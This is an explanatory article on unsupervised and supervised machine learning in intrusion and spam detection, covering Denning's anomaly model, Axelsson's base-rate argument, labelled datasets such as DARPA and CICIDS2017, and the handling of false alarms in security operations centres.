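# Unsupervised and self-directed learning in security systems, and its risks

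## What a security system learns and what it is allowed to do

Computer security systems are programs that look for attacks on machines, networks and accounts, and some also act to stop them. The simplest apply handwritten rules, such as "raise an alert if any machine contacts this address". Others learn from data. The most familiar method is to train them on many examples that people have labeled as attacks or as harmless. In unsupervised learning, the system receives raw records of activity without labels and finds structure in them, most often by building a model of what is normal. Self-directed learning is a looser term for any system that itself chooses what to learn from, when to update or which actions to try.

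Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), report that in some industries the number of events that might signal an attack has grown from several hundred to several million a day. A system that learns without labels is useful because no team can read that many records, let alone label them, and nobody has labelled examples of an attack that nobody has yet seen. But without labels to check the system against, it is harder to tell whether it works. If it also keeps changing by itself, an attacker may be able to steer what it learns. If it can lock accounts, its mistakes can shut out legitimate users.

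### One suspicious login

Suppose an employee's account logs in to a company network from Zurich, and 40 minutes later logs in from São Paulo, some 9,600 kilometres away. The example comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an experiment whose designers planted 26 kinds of suspicious activity in system logs. Someone in Brazil may have the employee's password. Or the employee may still be in Zurich and have switched on a VPN, a service that sends traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that it seems to come from there.

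In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to handling attacks, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) sort security work into six functions. A shorter list, close to the one Musser and Garriott use, is enough for following a single login: prevention, detection, response and recovery.

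To prevent attacks, people patch known flaws and decide which accounts may reach which machines before anyone logs in. Software enforces those decisions at every login by checking the password and refusing accounts that lack permission. In the example, the São Paulo login goes through because the password is correct.

To a detection system, that login is at first just another event, a term Nelson and colleagues use for anything observable that happens on a computer system. Microsoft's login-protection service has a detector for this pattern. Microsoft says the algorithm uses the time between the two logins and the time the journey would take, and filters out obvious false alarms such as VPNs and places where colleagues regularly log in. It needs a learning period of 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first, for each new user. It also runs offline, after the login, so an intruder may already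 be reading the employee's mail when the result arrives. The service grades risk as low, medium or high, and Microsoft defines the grade as its degree of confidence that an outsider has the user's credentials.

At that point a human analyst often takes over. The analyst works in the security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles alerts. In Elastic's *Entra ID Protection*, a guide to alerts from the Microsoft service, the analyst identifies the account and compares the alert with the account's other activity, bearing in mind that frequent travel and VPNs are common harmless causes. The analyst can also phone the employee.

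If the employee is in Zurich and has no VPN, the response begins. The urgent part is containment, which means limiting the attack in progress, for example by disabling the account or isolating a machine. Software can do either almost at once. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment, but they also want staff to be able to choose and carry out the actions by hand. They note that an organisation's leaders may be the ones to decide on drastic steps, such as shutting down a critical service. Investigators also sometimes want to wait, because leaving the intruder connected for an hour may show them what the intruder is after, though the intruder may use that time to reach other machines.

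Remediation means removing an attack's effects or its cause, and it overlaps with recovery, the return to normal work. After the theft of one password, this may mean setting a new password and checking that the intruder left nothing behind. If the intruder got further, staff may have to rebuild machines from clean backups. Software does most of the copying, while people decide what to restore first and when the incident is over. According to Nelson and colleagues, organisations in the past usually finished response and recovery within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

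### Two kinds of mistake

If the employee was using a VPN, the alert was a false positive, meaning harmless activity flagged as an attack. A real intruder who passes without an alert is a false negative. Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also causes more false alerts about travellers. Nelson and colleagues advise tuning both kinds of error to "acceptable levels", which leaves each organisation to decide what is acceptable.

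Attacks are so rare that even a tiny false-positive rate on harmless logins can bury the true alerts. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 784 million logins between machines inside the file-storage company Dropbox over 15 months. Filtering out print jobs, routine synchronisation and similar activity left about 3.5 million. An alert for every login that took a route not seen recently would have produced more than 24,000 alerts, nearly all of them triggered by people doing their jobs.

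Ho and colleagues' own system, Hopper, looks more narrowly for chains of logins in which someone switches to another user's credentials and then uses them to enter a machine that the original user couldn't access. An intruder moving through a network usually has to do both. Hopper scores how unusual a chain is only when it is unclear from the logs who was behind it. Ho and colleagues report that it caught 309 of 327 attacks, with fewer than nine false positives a day on average. All but one of the attacks were simulated, while the harmless logins were real, so the detection rate is weaker evidence of how Hopper would perform in practice than the false-positive count is.

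### Ways of learning

The São Paulo login can serve to tell the main kinds of learning apart.

In supervised learning, analysts label many past logins as genuine or stolen. A model trains on those examples until it can label new ones, including the one from São Paulo. It works best on attacks that resemble those in its training examples.

In unsupervised learning, the model receives past logins without labels and finds regularities in them, such as an employee logging in from Zurich on weekday mornings. An anomaly detector models normal activity and flags departures from it, so it would flag a login by that employee from São Paulo. The flag alone does not show whether the login is an attack or the employee is on holiday.

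Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data by hiding part of a record and having the model predict it. If the model predicts "Zurich" and the record contains "São Paulo", the mismatch is a warning sign. *ADALog* (2025) applies this method to the words in log entries.

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trying actions, such as locking an account, asking for a second proof of identity or doing nothing. After each attempt it receives a numerical reward, perhaps positive for stopping an intruder and negative for locking out an employee by mistake. Over many attempts it learns which action tends to bring a higher reward in each situation.

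Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a model on many small tasks, such as recognising a particular kind of attack from a few examples. When analysts then find a new trick for stealing logins and have only five confirmed cases, the model can learn to recognise it from those five. In this example the model still needs labels, but only a few.

These categories overlap. Musser and Garriott point out that unsupervised methods can sometimes match attacks to known profiles, and that supervised methods can sometimes detect anomalies. Training without labels can also still depend on human judgement. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) presents a detector, CAPTAIN, that scores how badly a language model predicts each log entry from the entries before it. CAPTAIN trains without attack labels, but it trains only on benign logs, and someone needs good grounds for believing those logs are benign.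 The choice of logs matters a good deal. In the *ADALog* experiments, a general language model gave nearly random results until the researchers trained it further on normal log data.

### Four changes that need not come together

Security systems have recently changed in at least four ways, though it is easy to describe the changes as a single shift from narrow tools that people ran to broad ones that run themselves. A system can change in any one of these ways while staying the same in the others.

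The learning signal is the feedback used during training to measure how well a model is doing. It may be a person's label, a hidden word the model must predict, or a reward. Replacing labels with hidden words changes what people can check, because the training data no longer gives them a set of agreed answers, but it doesn't determine how they use the finished model.

Whether a model keeps changing after it is installed is separate from whether it learns from human labels. NIST (2025), in its classification of attacks on machine learning, distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage, and in the simplest case the model stays fixed once deployed. But a supervised spam filter can retrain every night on the messages that users have marked as junk. It keeps changing while still learning only from human labels, and anyone who can mark messages can influence it. A company can also train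 an unsupervised model on one year's logins and then leave it alone, which works until people's habits change. Musser and Garriott recall that many businesses had this problem in 2020, when millions of employees suddenly began working from home and anomaly detectors became much less useful until they had learned new baselines.

Systems also differ in breadth, meaning how much of the organisation's activity reaches them. A basic spam filter handles one message at a time. A broader system could connect the impossible journey with other traces of the same attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a scenario of this sort, in which a compromised laptop also produces a login from an unknown device, the use of production tools at night, an unfamiliar unsigned program and regular contact with an outside machine. Most of these events have innocent explanations individually,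 but the combination is much harder to explain away. Connecting them does not require learning, because the software that Nelson and colleagues recommend for gathering related records from many sources can run entirely on rules that people wrote.

The last property is authority, meaning whether the system may do anything besides report. The early spam filters that Musser and Garriott describe had considerable authority. Their designers collected a large body of mail, labelled each message as spam or legitimate, and calculated for each word the probability that a message containing it was spam. The filter combined those probabilities for each new message and could block the message automatically if the result passed a preset threshold. These filters were supervised and had a very narrow view, yet they could block mail without human approval. Hopper's anomaly score does not depend on labelled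 attacks and draws on logins from across a corporate network, but Hopper only sends alerts to analysts. A system can even act without having learned anything, as a login page does when it locks an account after five wrong passwords.

Defence agents, programs that observe a system and choose defensive actions themselves, come closest to combining all four changes, but even they may not combine them all. In a joint report on autonomous cyber defence, CSET and the Alan Turing Institute describe researchers training such agents by reinforcement learning in simulated networks called gyms. An agent can do all its learning in a gym and then stay unchanged on a real network. Its owners could also let it recommend actions there and carry them out themselves.

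### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

People can confuse how a system learns with what it is allowed to do because "unsupervised" has two meanings. In machine learning, it means that the training data have no labels, but in ordinary speech it means that a machine runs with nobody watching. A spam filter that learns from labeled mail and blocks messages by itself is supervised in the technical sense but unsupervised in the everyday sense. The reverse is true of an anomaly detector that learns from unlabeled data and sends every alert to an analyst. "Autonomous" is a safer word for the everyday meaning.

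CSET and the Turing Institute drew on interviews with experts to set out requirements for defence systems, including that operators can follow what a system is doing and can redirect it or shut it down. Labelling the training data would meet neither requirement, so a system trained on labelled logins would need the same safeguards.

### An uneven history

In security, learning without labels largely came before learning from them. In Musser and Garriott's timeline, anomaly detectors that combined expert rules with statistical analysis to flag departures from normal date from 1986, more than a decade before the boom in supervised methods. DARPA, the US military's research agency, created its datasets for studying intrusion detection in 1999, and researchers first proposed machine learning for spam in 2002.

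Older methods have also stayed in use alongside newer ones. Musser and Garriott found that many organisations kept anomaly detection as a complement to tools that match known attacks. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tests large language models on suspicious login behaviour, adding them as a layer of analysis while keeping the hand-written rules and the statistical anomaly detector.

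## The first anomaly detectors and the problem of rare attacks, 1987–2000

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, presented an influential early design for anomaly detection in 1986 and published it in full the next year as *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She argued that most computers of the time had security flaws, that nobody could hope to find and fix them all, and that replacing the machines was rarely practical. Even on a machine without flaws, employees could misuse their legitimate access. Denning therefore proposed watching how people used the machines. She hypothesized that anyone exploiting a weakness has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal use could reveal them.

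### Denning's model

Denning uses "subject" for whoever acts on the computer, usually a user or a program running for one, and "object" for what the subject acts on, such as a file or a printer. Every action leaves an audit record with six fields: the subject, the action, the object, any error that resulted, the resources used and the time. In one of Denning's examples, a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a system library without permission to write there. The command leaves three records, because Smith ran the copying program, read the game file and failed to write to the library.

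A profile summarises such records to describe how a subject normally behaves. It pairs a measurement with a statistical model of its usual values. Denning suggested profiling login frequency, which she thought might expose an intruder using a stolen account at hours when its owner was normally away.

Suppose the system counts one employee's logins in each working hour. From past hours it calculates the mean, $m$, and the standard deviation, $s$, which measures how widely the counts usually spread around the mean. It then flags any new count $x$ for which

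$$|x - m| > d \times s$$

where $d$ is a number that somebody has chosen. If the employee averages three logins an hour with a standard deviation of one, and $d$ is 4, the limit is seven. An eighth login within the hour raises an alarm.

The limits come from each person's own history, so nobody has to label any hour as good or bad. Ten logins an hour can be normal for a system administrator and strange for an accountant. Denning also suggested giving recent observations more weight, which would let a profile follow changing habits.

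To estimate how often this profile would flag an innocent hour, Denning pointed to Chebyshev's inequality, which says that for any distribution, at most $1/d^2$ of values lie more than $d$ standard deviations from the mean. With $d$ at 4, that is at most one hour in 16. If logins followed a bell curve, the rate would be about one in 16,000, but there is no particular reason to expect that they do. For a single profile, the bound allows up to 2.5 false alarms per employee in a 40-hour week, or 2,500 a week in a company of a thousand people.

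Denning left open whether anyone could distinguish anomalies caused by intruders from other anomalies. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised the same doubt much more forcefully in 2010.

### Signatures

The main alternative was signature detection, in which people decide in advance what an attack looks like and the software searches for it. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) gives a simple modern example of a rule that raises an alert when an incoming web request names OpenVAS, a free program for finding security holes, as its sender. The rule is easy to understand, but an attacker can avoid it by changing the name.

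The Swedish researcher Stefan Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared signature detection with anomaly detection. Signatures should detect known attacks promptly but have trouble with new ones. Writing them more generally can catch more variants of an attack but causes more false alarms. Anomaly detectors might catch attacks that nobody has described, but an attacker might also gradually train one to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two approaches in 1988.

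Signatures are still used. *Ruling the Rules*, a study of a company that monitors hundreds of networks for its clients, examined 130,000 signatures. Even old signatures can still be useful. Of the 42 incidents that Teuwen and Zambon studied, ten set off only signatures that nobody had updated for more than two years, while detecting four others depended on a signature no more than a week old.

### Axelsson's argument

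*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the factor that limits a detector's performance, "contrary to what has previously been thought". The reason is the base rate, the share of events that are attacks. When attacks are very rare, even a tiny error rate on harmless events produces more false alarms than real ones. People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge probabilities by intuition, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

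Let $I$ stand for an intrusion and $A$ for an alarm. A laboratory test can measure $P(A \mid I)$, the probability of an alarm given an intrusion, and $P(A \mid \neg I)$, the probability of an alarm given harmless activity. An analyst looking at an alarm needs the reverse, $P(I \mid A)$, the probability that there is an intrusion behind it. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

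Take a network with one million events a day, ten of them malicious. The detector catches 99% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of harmless events, which sounds excellent. It raises 9.9 true alarms a day on average and 1,000 false ones, so slightly under 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would barely help, because the true alarms would only rise from 9.9 to 10. Lowering the false positive rate makes far more difference:

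| Harmless events flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 91% |

Overall accuracy is a useless measure when attacks are this rare. The detector in the example classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly.

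Axelsson's own example was a small office with a couple of dozen users, and a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion touching ten records. He reached the same requirement of about one false alarm per 100,000 events, counting each group of ten records as an event. At that rate, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. He assumed staff might put up with half their alarms being false. He suspected even this was generous, based on studies of people running power stations and paper mills, but nobody had run the experiment with security staff.

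Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The two anomaly detectors in a 1993 study had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best signature detector in a test for DARPA came close to the target, although he couldn't obtain the data to check it. He concluded that anomaly detection might have a long way to go, but his evidence for that was fairly thin. Another detector that came close was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences. It flagged departures from the normal pattern of requests that programs make to the operating system, which most people would call anomaly detection. Axelsson also wrote that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

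### How far the arithmetic holds

Applying Bayes' rule to a security team's workload requires assumptions that are not part of the theorem. One is that alarms arrive independently and each needs a separate decision. If alarms come in bursts, the average numbers of true and false alarms stay the same, but the amount of work changes. Teuwen and Zambon describe a rule that treats a common piece of web software as a sign of malware. A single harmless program that uses this software sets off an alert with every request, and an analyst who recognises the program can dismiss all the alerts together.

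Attacks also come in bursts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed a break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research facility. In November 2021 an intruder entered a database server through an account that had no password, then used the server to scan and attack other machines. The server generated 1,100 alerts in under four hours, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine over four hours. A burst that large is hard to miss, but the first alert came only after the break-in, and nearly three and a half hours passed before an analyst cut the server off.

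The base rate changes as attackers come and go, and defenders can raise it by choosing where to look. If a filter cuts the million events to 10,000 and keeps all ten attacks, a detector with the same 0.1% false positive rate raises only about ten false alarms, so about half of its alarms are real. Hopper, the Dropbox login detector, gained much of its precision by examining only certain chains of logins. However, a detector that relies on a filter misses any attack the filter excludes.

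Axelsson's calculation also treats the detector's alarms as final. Suppose a second, equally accurate detector must agree before anyone gets an alert. If the two make mistakes independently, the false alarms in the example fall from 1,000 a day to one, and about nine in ten alerts are real. But if the same VPN causes both detectors to make the same mistake, the second adds nothing. Real second reviewers are also less reliable than the second detector in this example. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, cites operational data suggesting that experienced human analysts reject 70–80% of false alarms. The agent it tested rejected 73% and kept 97% of the real attacks. At those rates, the example would still have about 266 false alarms and 9.6 true ones a day, so only 3.5% of the remaining alerts would be real.

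A second stage does better when it brings in new evidence. SWIDE, a network detector, first identifies attack attempts and then matches them with their consequences. *Results and Supplimentaries*, a Chinese University of Hong Kong page by SWIDE's designers, reports that across more than 5,000 corporate users, the system cut about 79 million attack alerts a day to some 34,000 apparent successes. People can plausibly check that many, since it is roughly seven per user.

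Another option is to wait before responding to a signal. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait, since responding to every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless.

### Combining and grouping alerts

If one attack leaves several traces, it makes sense to score them together. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a simple version of this idea on eight sets of alerts. Their software raises an alert's score when many alerts, or several different kinds of alert, occur on the same machine around the same time. The score also depends on how severe, rare and irregular the alerts are. Analysts then work down the list from the highest score until they run out of time.

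In the dataset with the smallest share of true alerts, 44 of 9,186, the combined score put 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the list, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. This is a large improvement, but an analyst reading that top tenth would still see about 20 false alerts for every true one. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth combined real company activity with a simulated attack, and the method did very well on it.

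The most useful single clue was different kinds of alert appearing close together. Rarity alone did not do significantly better than chance. This counts against the expectation that unusual alerts are the dangerous ones, but it doesn't refute Denning, because Uetz and colleagues measured the rarity of the alerts, not of the underlying behaviour. Yang and colleagues did find unusually rare combinations of alerts in real attacks, but they examined only three attacks.

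Grouping alerts can delay the analyst, because the best scores used alerts from before and after the one in question. With a one-hour window, the analyst has to wait half an hour for a ranking. An attacker who knows about the window can spread the steps of an attack over a longer period. Merging alerts can also destroy evidence. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring software summarised many scans in single alerts that omitted the machines scanned, and Yang and colleagues could read the target directly from only about half of all alerts.

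### False alarms in working security centres

Researchers studying real networks rarely report Axelsson's false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, because nobody knows whether each event was an attack. They usually report the share of alerts that are false, which depends heavily on what they count as false.

Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million alerts that the supercomputing centre's network monitor produced between December 2020 and July 2022:

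| Cause of the alert | Share |
|---|---:|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as the centre's own staff scanning for weaknesses. If only successful attacks count as true, 99.99% of these alerts were false. If failed attacks also count as true, about 73% were false. If "false" means that the software misidentified the activity, the figure is probably no higher than the 24% that nobody could explain. Even the 0.01% is hard to interpret, because it represents 1,114 alerts from only three attacks, and the database break-in alone accounts for 1,101 of them.

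Practitioners draw the same distinction. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives* (2022), interviewed 21 of them, who attributed most supposed false positives to benign triggers. In these cases the software has matched the pattern correctly but lacks information about the organisation, for instance that an old server with weak encryption is about to be retired. Better pattern recognition would therefore not remove these alarms.

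Teuwen and Zambon used a stricter standard, counting an alert as false unless it led to an incident report. They studied two clients of a commercial security operations centre, which generally reported an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded. In 390 days, signature rules produced about 30 million alerts and the centre reported 42 incidents, or one for every 700,000 alerts. The total includes alerts from rules that the centre had suppressed for being too noisy, so analysts did not face all 30 million. A small minority of rules produced most of the false alerts, while about 80% of the rules that fired produced less than one alert a day.

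*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers in 208 organisations judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from a new detection agent to be correct. The implied false-alert rate of about 20% is far lower than Teuwen and Zambon's near-100%, but the two figures measure different things. Microsoft's figure depends on customers' judgements of which alerts were false. Few customers give such feedback, and those who do may not be typical. The agent also adds alerts to incidents already under investigation, where attacks are much more common than in raw network traffic. The gap between the two rates is therefore weak evidence of which technology is better.

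None of these figures includes the attacks that raised no alarm. Yang and colleagues had records of 11 successful attacks from 2018 to 2022, and the network alerts did not reveal four of them.

Efforts to reduce false alarms can create more such gaps. When a signature rule is too noisy, analysts often add an exclusion, such as "ignore this if the backup program did it". Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. Its maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Among exclusions based on a program's location or filename, 64% would let through an attacker with no special privileges who chose the right filename. Exclusions lasted just as long in rules that were the collection's only protection against a particular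 technique.

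## Labelled attack data and the limits of learning from it, 1998–2010

While researchers argued over whether anomaly detectors could ever be precise enough, supervised learning was doing well against junk email. Spam is unusually well suited to it because people already label their mail when they delete some of it as junk, and the recipient is the best judge of whether a message was welcome. The filter only has to decide whether a message is spam, and its owner can count its mistakes by looking through the inbox and the junk folder.

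### Training a spam filter

The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to catch spam before trying statistics. A crude rule that looked for the word "click" did surprisingly well, catching 79.7% of his spam and flagging 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes the statistical filter that replaced the rules.

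Training starts with two collections of labelled mail, in Graham's case about 4,000 messages each. A program splits every message into words, including hidden parts such as server names, and counts how often each word occurs in each collection. It then works out a spam probability for every word. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gives the example of "cash", which occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 3 of 500 legitimate ones:

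$$p_{\text{cash}} = \frac{200/1000}{200/1000 + 3/500} \approx 0.97$$

When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them:

$$P = \frac{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15}}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{15} + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{15})}$$

If $P$ is above 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder. Suppose a short message has only two telling words, "cash" at 0.97 and "offers" at 0.96, so the formula gives 0.999. If the message also contains a colleague's name, which never occurs in spam and so gets Graham's minimum of 0.01, the result drops to 0.89 and the message is delivered.

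Graham considered $P$ an actual probability, but that claim is too strong. The formula treats each word as independent evidence, although "dear" and "madam" tend to appear together, and it assumes that spam and legitimate mail are equally common. It still sorts messages very well. Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and marked no legitimate mail as spam, but these results came from his own mailbox, which was full of programming terms that spammers hardly ever used.

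Musser and Garriott date the first proposals for machine learning against spam to 2002, but Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, had already tested a similar filter in 1998. They trained it on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. They also took account of the fact that losing a real message is much worse than seeing a junk one. If it is $C$ times worse, the filter should discard a message only when

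$$P > \frac{C}{1+C}$$

They set the threshold at 99.9%, which amounts to treating the loss of one legitimate message as equal to letting 999 junk messages into the inbox. Their formula, like Graham's, assumed that words occur independently. They doubted that its probabilities were accurate, but the threshold worked reasonably well in practice.

Using words alone, the filter would have thrown away 5 of the 76 legitimate test messages, going by the reported percentages. Adding some phrases and about 20 other clues, such as the time of day and whether the sender's address ended in ".edu", cut that to zero, while only 3 of 175 junk messages got through. That result is encouraging, but with only 76 legitimate messages tested, the true error rate could still be a few percent.

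### Recognising malicious programs

Malicious programs, or malware, offered similar conditions, because people had already collected thousands of samples and the classifier again only had to choose between two labels. In *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* (2001), Schultz, Eskin and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,265 malicious and 1,001 clean programs. Their most accurate classifier worked much like a spam filter, using the readable text inside program files in place of the words in a message. It detected 97.4% of the malicious programs it had not trained on, compared with 33.8% for a signature scanner they built as a baseline.

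The scanner had no false positives, however, while the classifier flagged 3.8% of clean programs. That would mean more than 100 false alarms on a computer with 3,000 clean programs. A stricter setting flagged 0.39% of clean programs but caught 65.6% of malicious ones.

The data also had problems. The researchers took their labels from a commercial virus scanner, so the classifier was learning to reproduce an existing product's judgments. Most of the clean programs came from a new installation of Windows 98 with Microsoft Office, and the classifier treated the word "windows" as strong evidence that a program was clean. This may reflect where the files came from more than how malware works. "New" programs meant only those the classifier hadn't trained on, and some may have been older than its training examples.

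Kolter and Maloof (2006) ran a more convincing test in *Learning to detect and classify malicious executables in the wild*. They trained detectors on short byte sequences from 1,651 malicious and 1,971 harmless programs, then tried them on 291 malicious programs discovered after they had finished collecting the training data. The best detector caught 98% of these at a setting intended to flag 5% of harmless programs. Although 5% is a high false-alarm rate, the result suggests that new malware often resembles old malware closely enough for a classifier to recognise it.

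Both kinds of classifier did worse when they had to make finer distinctions. When Sahami and colleagues trained a filter to separate pornographic junk from other junk, the share of junk it caught fell from 94% to 77%, even though they counted either junk label as correct. Kolter and Maloof's results fell from 0.996 to around 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, when they tried to predict what a malicious program does, such as opening a back door. They blamed the drop on having fewer examples and on the difficulty of getting proper labels.

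### The DARPA and KDD Cup data

Researchers studying network attacks had few labelled examples. Companies are reluctant to share traffic that contains private messages, and nobody can reliably label all of it. DARPA therefore funded tests in which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built an artificial network and attacked it. Because the laboratory launched the attacks itself, it knew which traffic was malicious.

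*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes the second round of tests. The team used software to generate traffic meant to resemble that of a government site with hundreds of users and thousands of machines. They launched more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and provided three weeks of training data and two of test data. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, the first and third weeks of training data contained no attacks, so that anomaly detectors could learn what was normal. The detectors from the eight participating sites raised fewer than ten false alarms a day.

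The KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, used a version of the 1998 data in 1999. The organisers turned raw traffic into about five million training records, each describing one connection with 41 measurements, such as its duration and the number of failed logins. People who knew little about networks could then use the data easily. But about 80% of the training records were attacks, whereas most connections on a real network are normal. In 2009, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about 78% of the training records were duplicates. A classifier could score very well by recognising a few floods of nearly identical connections.

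In an early criticism of the DARPA data, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh complained that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated it. The data-mining newsletter KDnuggets summarised the problem in 2007, saying that nobody had shown that the traffic looked real and that its volume was far below that of a real medium-sized network.

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server and found signs that a detector could catch some attacks by relying on quirks of the simulation. The best-known quirk involves the "time to live", a counter in every internet packet that each router lowers by one. KDnuggets reports that every malicious packet in the data had a value of 126 or 253, while almost every harmless one had 127 or 254.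 A simple rule that checked only this value could find the attacks in this data but would be useless on any other network.

The simulation could also make false alarms look rarer than they are on real networks. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009) point out in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* that the background traffic lacked damaged or unusual packets. Real networks produce many such packets, and anomaly detectors are likely to flag them. A rate of fewer than ten false alarms a day on the DARPA network is therefore weak evidence of the rate on any other network. According to KDnuggets, researchers still used the data because they had nothing better.

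### Sommer and Paxson's argument

By 2010, researchers had published many papers on detecting network attacks with machine learning, but very few such systems were in use. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, network security researchers in Berkeley, tried to explain the gap in *Outside the Closed World*. They focused mainly on anomaly detection and argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded.

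They began with the premise that learning algorithms are good at finding things similar to the examples they were trained on. A spam filter is trained on thousands of examples of both spam and legitimate mail, and only has to classify a new message by which it resembles more. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and must flag whatever doesn't fit as suspicious. This works if the examples cover everything normal, which computer scientists call the closed-world assumption, but real networks constantly produce harmless activity that nobody has recorded before. This argument counts against anomaly detectors much more than against classifiers trained on labelled attacks, so it is partly an argument for labels.

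Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation or spam filtering. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little. A spam filter's serious mistakes are mostly blocked legitimate messages, so its designers can let through a fair amount of spam to avoid them, as Sahami and colleagues did with their 99.9% threshold. Designers of intrusion detectors can't make this trade as easily, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed intruder can do serious damage. Sommer and Paxson cited Axelsson's base-rate calculation to show how quickly false alarms accumulate.

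Good training data were scarce because labelled attacks from real networks were hard to get, and it was difficult to be sure that a recording of supposedly normal traffic contained no attacks. The public alternatives, the DARPA and KDD Cup data, were about ten years old when Sommer and Paxson wrote that they considered them inadequate for new research.

Their best-known objection concerns what they called the semantic gap, the distance between "this is abnormal" and "this is an attack". A detector might correctly report that a machine has started sending far more data than usual, but an analyst needs to know whether someone is stealing files or has started a new backup, and the traffic may not show which. Whether an activity is acceptable can also depend on local policy, since a university may allow file sharing that a bank forbids. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also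 had much the same trouble with rule-based detectors, whose alerts could correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation.

Even within one network, the amount of traffic, the length of connections and the mix of programs can vary enormously and unpredictably over periods from seconds to hours. A detector has to tolerate these swings to avoid repeated false alarms, but it may then miss attacks. Averaging over longer periods gives steadier figures but can hide a brief attack.

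Detectors are hard to evaluate because privacy concerns keep researchers from obtaining real traffic, simulations leave out much of what makes real traffic difficult, and attackers may change their behaviour to avoid detection. A high score is also of little use if nobody knows what the detector has learned to recognise, and Sommer and Paxson thought that researchers paid too little attention to why a detector succeeded or failed.

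In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Sommer and Paxson did not reject machine learning for intrusion detection, but they asked researchers to use it for narrow, well-understood purposes. Researchers should specify which attacks a system is meant to find, explain why learning suits that task, and understand what the system can and can't do. Hopper, the Dropbox login detector, fits this advice well because it looks for only one kind of attack.

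### Later audits

Newer datasets were meant to fix the problems of the old ones. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CICIDS2017 by simulating users and attacks on a varied network, and it became widely used. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined its raw traffic and the software that had processed it.

The dataset consists of 2.8 million flows, records that each summarise a network connection. Its makers labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between the attacker's and the victim's machines during a set period, without checking what it contained. Many of the flows labelled as attacks were empty or failed connections. The software that recorded the flows also split connections incorrectly. Each side of a connection has to signal that it has finished, but the software closed its record after the first signal and counted the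 remaining packets as a new flow. These leftovers made up 25.9% of the dataset. One of the attack tools didn't work, because it instructed the server to close the connections that it was supposed to keep open.

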